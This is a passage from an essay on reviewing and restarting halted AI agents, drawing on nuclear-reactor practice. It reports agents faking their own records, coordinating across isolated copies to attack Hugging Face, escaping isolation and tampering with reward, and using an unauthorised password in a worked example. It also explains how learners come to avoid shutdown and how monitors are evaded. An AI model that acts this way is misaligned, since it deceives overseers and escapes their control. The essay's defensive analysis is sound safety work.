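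The research laboratory Transluce has the most fully described terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce's staff six weeks from early December, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although such a model was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

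Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. In 2024 OpenAI said that this committee could delay a model's release until safety concerns had been addressed. Restarting a training run is a different decision, but the committee would be a natural place to settle a dispute over a restart.

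Gyges does not believe METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has no authority that the company cannot take away. He also points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. There is evidence that such dependence affects reviewers' work. METR's investigators at OpenAI wrote in their report on the incident that they knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The pressure would be worse for a reviewer whose objection held up a training run.

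Outsiders who know a company's systems are still useful. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator already on site could run a similar test before a restart without months of preparation.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in decisions. A modest remedy would be to let an evaluator block a restart for a limited time, say 72 hours, after which a board committee would have to uphold or overrule the objection in writing. Under the NRC's guidelines, a reactor's restart similarly goes to a committee if either reviewer objects. For the evaluator's right to be effective, the contract would have to prevent the developer from ending the evaluator's access during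 a dispute.

### Restarting without a root cause

Investigators often cannot establish why a model misbehaved. In July 2026 METR proposed that independent researchers should lead or review inquiries into the most serious incidents. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Their questions would include whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggested starting with narrower ones.

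Reviewers can divide a restart decision in the same way. They can usually establish what the agent did, and whether the safeguards held, long before they know why. If the safeguards held, or have since been shown to work, the inquiry into why can continue after a restart.

Developers can also test a suspected cause by experiment. Anthropic suspected that faulty training tasks, which a model can pass by cheating, had contributed to its incidents, so it deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its isolated environment, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. It had behaved much less badly before the extra training. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, though not that it caused the real incidents. This result is a good reason to repair the tasks before resuming training, but it does not justify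 relaxing the isolation.

AI developers also have an advantage over reactor owners, who cannot run the same accident again. If the records are complete, developers can put a copy of the model back in the situation that led to the halt hundreds of times. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Salem's trip breakers, 300 replays without a repeat show with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs less than

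3 / 300 = 1%

of the time in that situation. This says little about different situations, and a model that recognises the replay as a test may behave better than it would in real work.

### One fault in many copies

Copies of an AI model share its faults, so a halt in one copy is evidence about the rest, whereas a pump failure at one reactor may not mean that pumps elsewhere are faulty. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Reviewing each agent's halt separately would have missed this coordination.

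The reply is to review related halts together and restart a few copies first. Suppose a fault shows up in one task out of 1,000. If 1,000 copies do 100 tasks each on the first day, it will occur about 100 times. If only 30 copies restart, they will do 3,000 tasks, and the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%,

at a cost of about three occurrences instead of 100. The small restart works only if the monitor recognises the fault and the 30 copies get the same sort of work as the others. It would not reveal a fault that appears only when many agents can communicate.

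The second reviewer must not share the fault either. Another copy of the same model might accept the same bad reasoning, even though it would be easy to have it approve restarts. Salem's two shift supervisors had a similar problem because they had the same training.

### The halted system as witness

An AI agent can often explain why it stopped, and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked may be the best record of what happened. But the agent may itself be at fault. METR's investigators found that agents had researched how to edit or fake their own records, mainly to fool an automated scorer. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained faked passages, all of them small. The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

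Training can also make a model's account of its own behavior less reliable. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on some models' written reasoning, which developers try to avoid because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing.

Reviewers can rely less on the agent's own account by starting with records it could not write to, such as the logs of the databases and networks it used. OpenAI runs detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or word fragment, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated systems to investigate. Those detectors can be wrong, but they do not rely on what the model says about itself. The agent's explanation is still useful because it can point reviewers to a file or message they would otherwise have missed, which they can then check for themselves.

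### Saved memory

Restarting an agent from where it stopped saves work, but it may restore whatever led to the shutdown. The session contains the agent's earlier conclusions and plans as well as the user's instructions, so an agent that had begun planning a way around a safeguard may resume that plan.

Restarting with a fresh agent is not necessarily safer. At OpenAI, the agent that had started the main message board gave a newly arrived agent a dossier of its research into cheating. The new agent, which had been given the same task, went on to direct hundreds of other agents. Closing the first agent's session would have achieved little while its notes remained on the shared server.

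A clean restart therefore has to cover everything the new agent can read, including notes and shared folders. The operator can keep verified results, such as a list of completed files, and discard the reasoning that produced them. Discarding the reasoning loses some useful knowledge, so it may be excessive after a dropped connection, but it is much easier to justify when nobody knows why the agent misbehaved.

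### When approval becomes routine

People who approve hundreds of harmless restarts may stop looking for harmful ones. Sending them fewer cases and asking for a written reason instead of a click both help, though people soon learn to paste in the same reason every time.

A better check is for an organisation to slip halts with a known danger into the queue and count how many its reviewers release. If a reviewer catches all of 30 planted cases, then by the rule of thumb, their miss rate is likely below 10%. That is a weak guarantee for a severe risk, but planted cases would quickly expose a reviewer who approves everything. They also need to resemble real cases, or reviewers will learn to spot them.

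### Can a system learn to avoid its own halts?

An AI system that learns from rewards may learn to prevent its own shutdown or to cause it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that if the system gets no reward after a shutdown, it can do better by preventing the shutdown when it expects positive rewards, or by causing it when it expects negative ones. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) examines how to build a learner that does neither.

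Their answer depends on how the system values an action. Imagine a delivery robot with two routes. The short route is worth 10 points, but a guard stops the robot halfway along it on half of its trips, and it then earns nothing. The long route is worth 6 points and has no guard. Two standard learning methods treat the guard differently. In both, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the weight given to later rewards, and Q is the learned value of an action. A method called Q-learning moves its estimate towards

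r + γ · max Q(s′, b),

where b ranges over all the actions available next. It assumes that the robot will take the best of them, even if the guard in fact forced it to stop. The short route keeps its value of 10, and the robot goes on using it.

A method called Sarsa moves its estimate towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that actually followed, including a forced stop. With γ = 1 and no reward until the end, the short route is now worth

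0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,

which is less than 6. The robot learns to take the long way round to avoid the guard.

Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if the policy it learns tends towards the best one for a world without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, and that a simple change gives it to Sarsa. Two of the conditions are that the system keeps exploring and that interruptions sometimes fail to take effect, since a robot that was stopped every time would never find out what lies beyond the point where it was stopped. The probability that an interruption takes effect can rise towards 1, but only slowly enough to meet these conditions.

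These conditions limit what a developer can conclude from the result. It holds only after unlimited experience, so the system may avoid interruptions before then. The interruption must also override the system's actions. If it instead ends the task or freezes the system in place, as many real halts do, even a Q-learning system can learn to avoid it. The proof also covers only habits learned from reward, not a system that understands what a stop button does and reasons that being stopped would prevent it from finishing its task.

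When several agents learn together, each can learn from the others' interruptions as well as its own. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that the conditions that make agents safely interruptible when they observe one another's actions are not enough when they learn independently. Independent learners can still be made safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and exclude the affected experience from their learning.

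*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation where it seems to keep working and earning rewards, so that it never learns it was stopped. This might work for a simple robot, but it looks risky for a current AI model, because a model that has learned that its surroundings may be fake could treat real ones as fake too. The models in Anthropic's incidents did roughly that when they discounted evidence that they had reached the real internet.

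The problem is practical for today's developers, who commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* groups these methods with Sarsa as not safely interruptible without changes. Anthropic evidently took the risk seriously, because when it adapted its escape-blocking classifier for training, it changed the design to avoid giving models an incentive to evade the monitoring.

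Leaving halted runs out of the training data would remove the direct penalty for being stopped, but training would still favour whatever kind of cheating the monitor missed. If a model cheats in 100 runs and the monitor stops 90 of them, the other ten still earn a reward.

Rewarding halts has the opposite danger. If a model gets 1 point for success, 0 for failure and 0.3 for stopping to ask, it does best by stopping whenever its chance of success is below 30%, even if nothing is wrong. If it gets no points for stopping, it does best by always trying, even on an impossible task. Teaching a model to do that is risky, since many of the agents at OpenAI that looked for ways to cheat had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. Developers could include deliberately contradictory or impossible tasks in training and reward halts only on those. They would then know which halts were justified,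 but only for the kinds of tasks they had thought of.

The safest restart rules keep the consequences of a halt out of the system's training. If halts that lead to a long review also lead to lower scores, training can teach the model to avoid halting. Equipment outside the model should also keep it halted, for instance by revoking its passwords, so that the stop does not depend on what the model has learned.

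### A worked example: customer records

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to move 200,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent works in batches of 1,000, copying each batch and then deleting the originals. After 80 batches, it comes to records marked "legal hold: do not delete". The project manager has instructed it to delete every original. The agent reports the conflict and stops.

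The company first preserves the evidence. A separate program withdraws the agent's access to both databases and saves its instructions, session, notes and model version. The company also keeps the databases' logs, which the agent could not alter. It does this before anyone questions the agent or corrects the instructions, because an early repair can destroy evidence, as it did at Salem.

The cause is easy to find in this case. The project manager wrote the deletion instruction without knowing about a dispute that required the legal department to keep some records. The agent's explanation matches this, and the instructions and markings confirm it. No one has to know how the model detected the conflict, because the company wanted it to stop.

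The company then checks that the new database contains 80,000 records and the old one 120,000. Since the originals of the moved records are gone, it compares every moved record with a backup made before the work began. It checks them all because a computer can do so easily, and an error-free sample of 300 would show only that fewer than about 1% were wrong, which could still mean nearly 800 damaged records. Staff also search the backup for legal holds in the first 80 batches, in case the agent deleted protected records before it noticed the markings. Suppose they find none.

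The manager responsible for customer data then decides whether to restart the system, using criteria the company wrote before the project started. The legal department must agree to the corrected instruction and can block the restart. The project manager supplies information but does not sign off on the restart, because a missed deadline would count against them personally. The review might take a couple of hours.

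The company keeps the completed work but starts a new agent session, because the old one still contains the contradictory instruction and perhaps half-formed ideas for getting round it, such as removing the markings. The new session gets the corrected instruction and a verified list of the 80 finished batches. Someone also clears the old agent's notes from the shared folder. The database now blocks deletion of any record on legal hold, so the protection no longer depends on the agent reading the marking. The agent moves one batch with deletion switched off, staff check it, and the remaining work resumes.

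### The same halt with one fact changed

Now suppose the logs show that, before it stopped, the agent had found an old administrator password and used it to log in to the system of the company's payment provider to look for information about the dispute. It changed nothing there, and it still stopped before deleting any protected records.

The company should no longer decide alone whether to restart the agent, because the agent has entered another organisation's system and the company's safeguards did not prevent it. The agent's explanation for stopping may be accurate but omit the most important event. Other customers may be using the same model, so the fault may affect them too.

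The company would keep the agent stopped, along with any others that had similar access, and inform the payment provider and the model's developer. No agent should reconnect to the payment provider's system without the provider's consent. An outside reviewer, or a regulator if the law provided for one, would decide whether the agent could be restarted. In the European Union, data protection authorities can already order a company to stop processing personal data, but they do not routinely approve restarts.

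That decision would need stronger evidence than the first one. The company would have to replace the exposed password and search for others. The developer could replay the task in a sealed copy of the system to see how often the model used a password it had not been given. The developer could also have the same model try to break out under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeded. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to run this breakout attempt before a hacking test.

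In the meantime, an ordinary program with no AI model can copy the remaining 120,000 records, which would remove much of the pressure to let the agent resume early.
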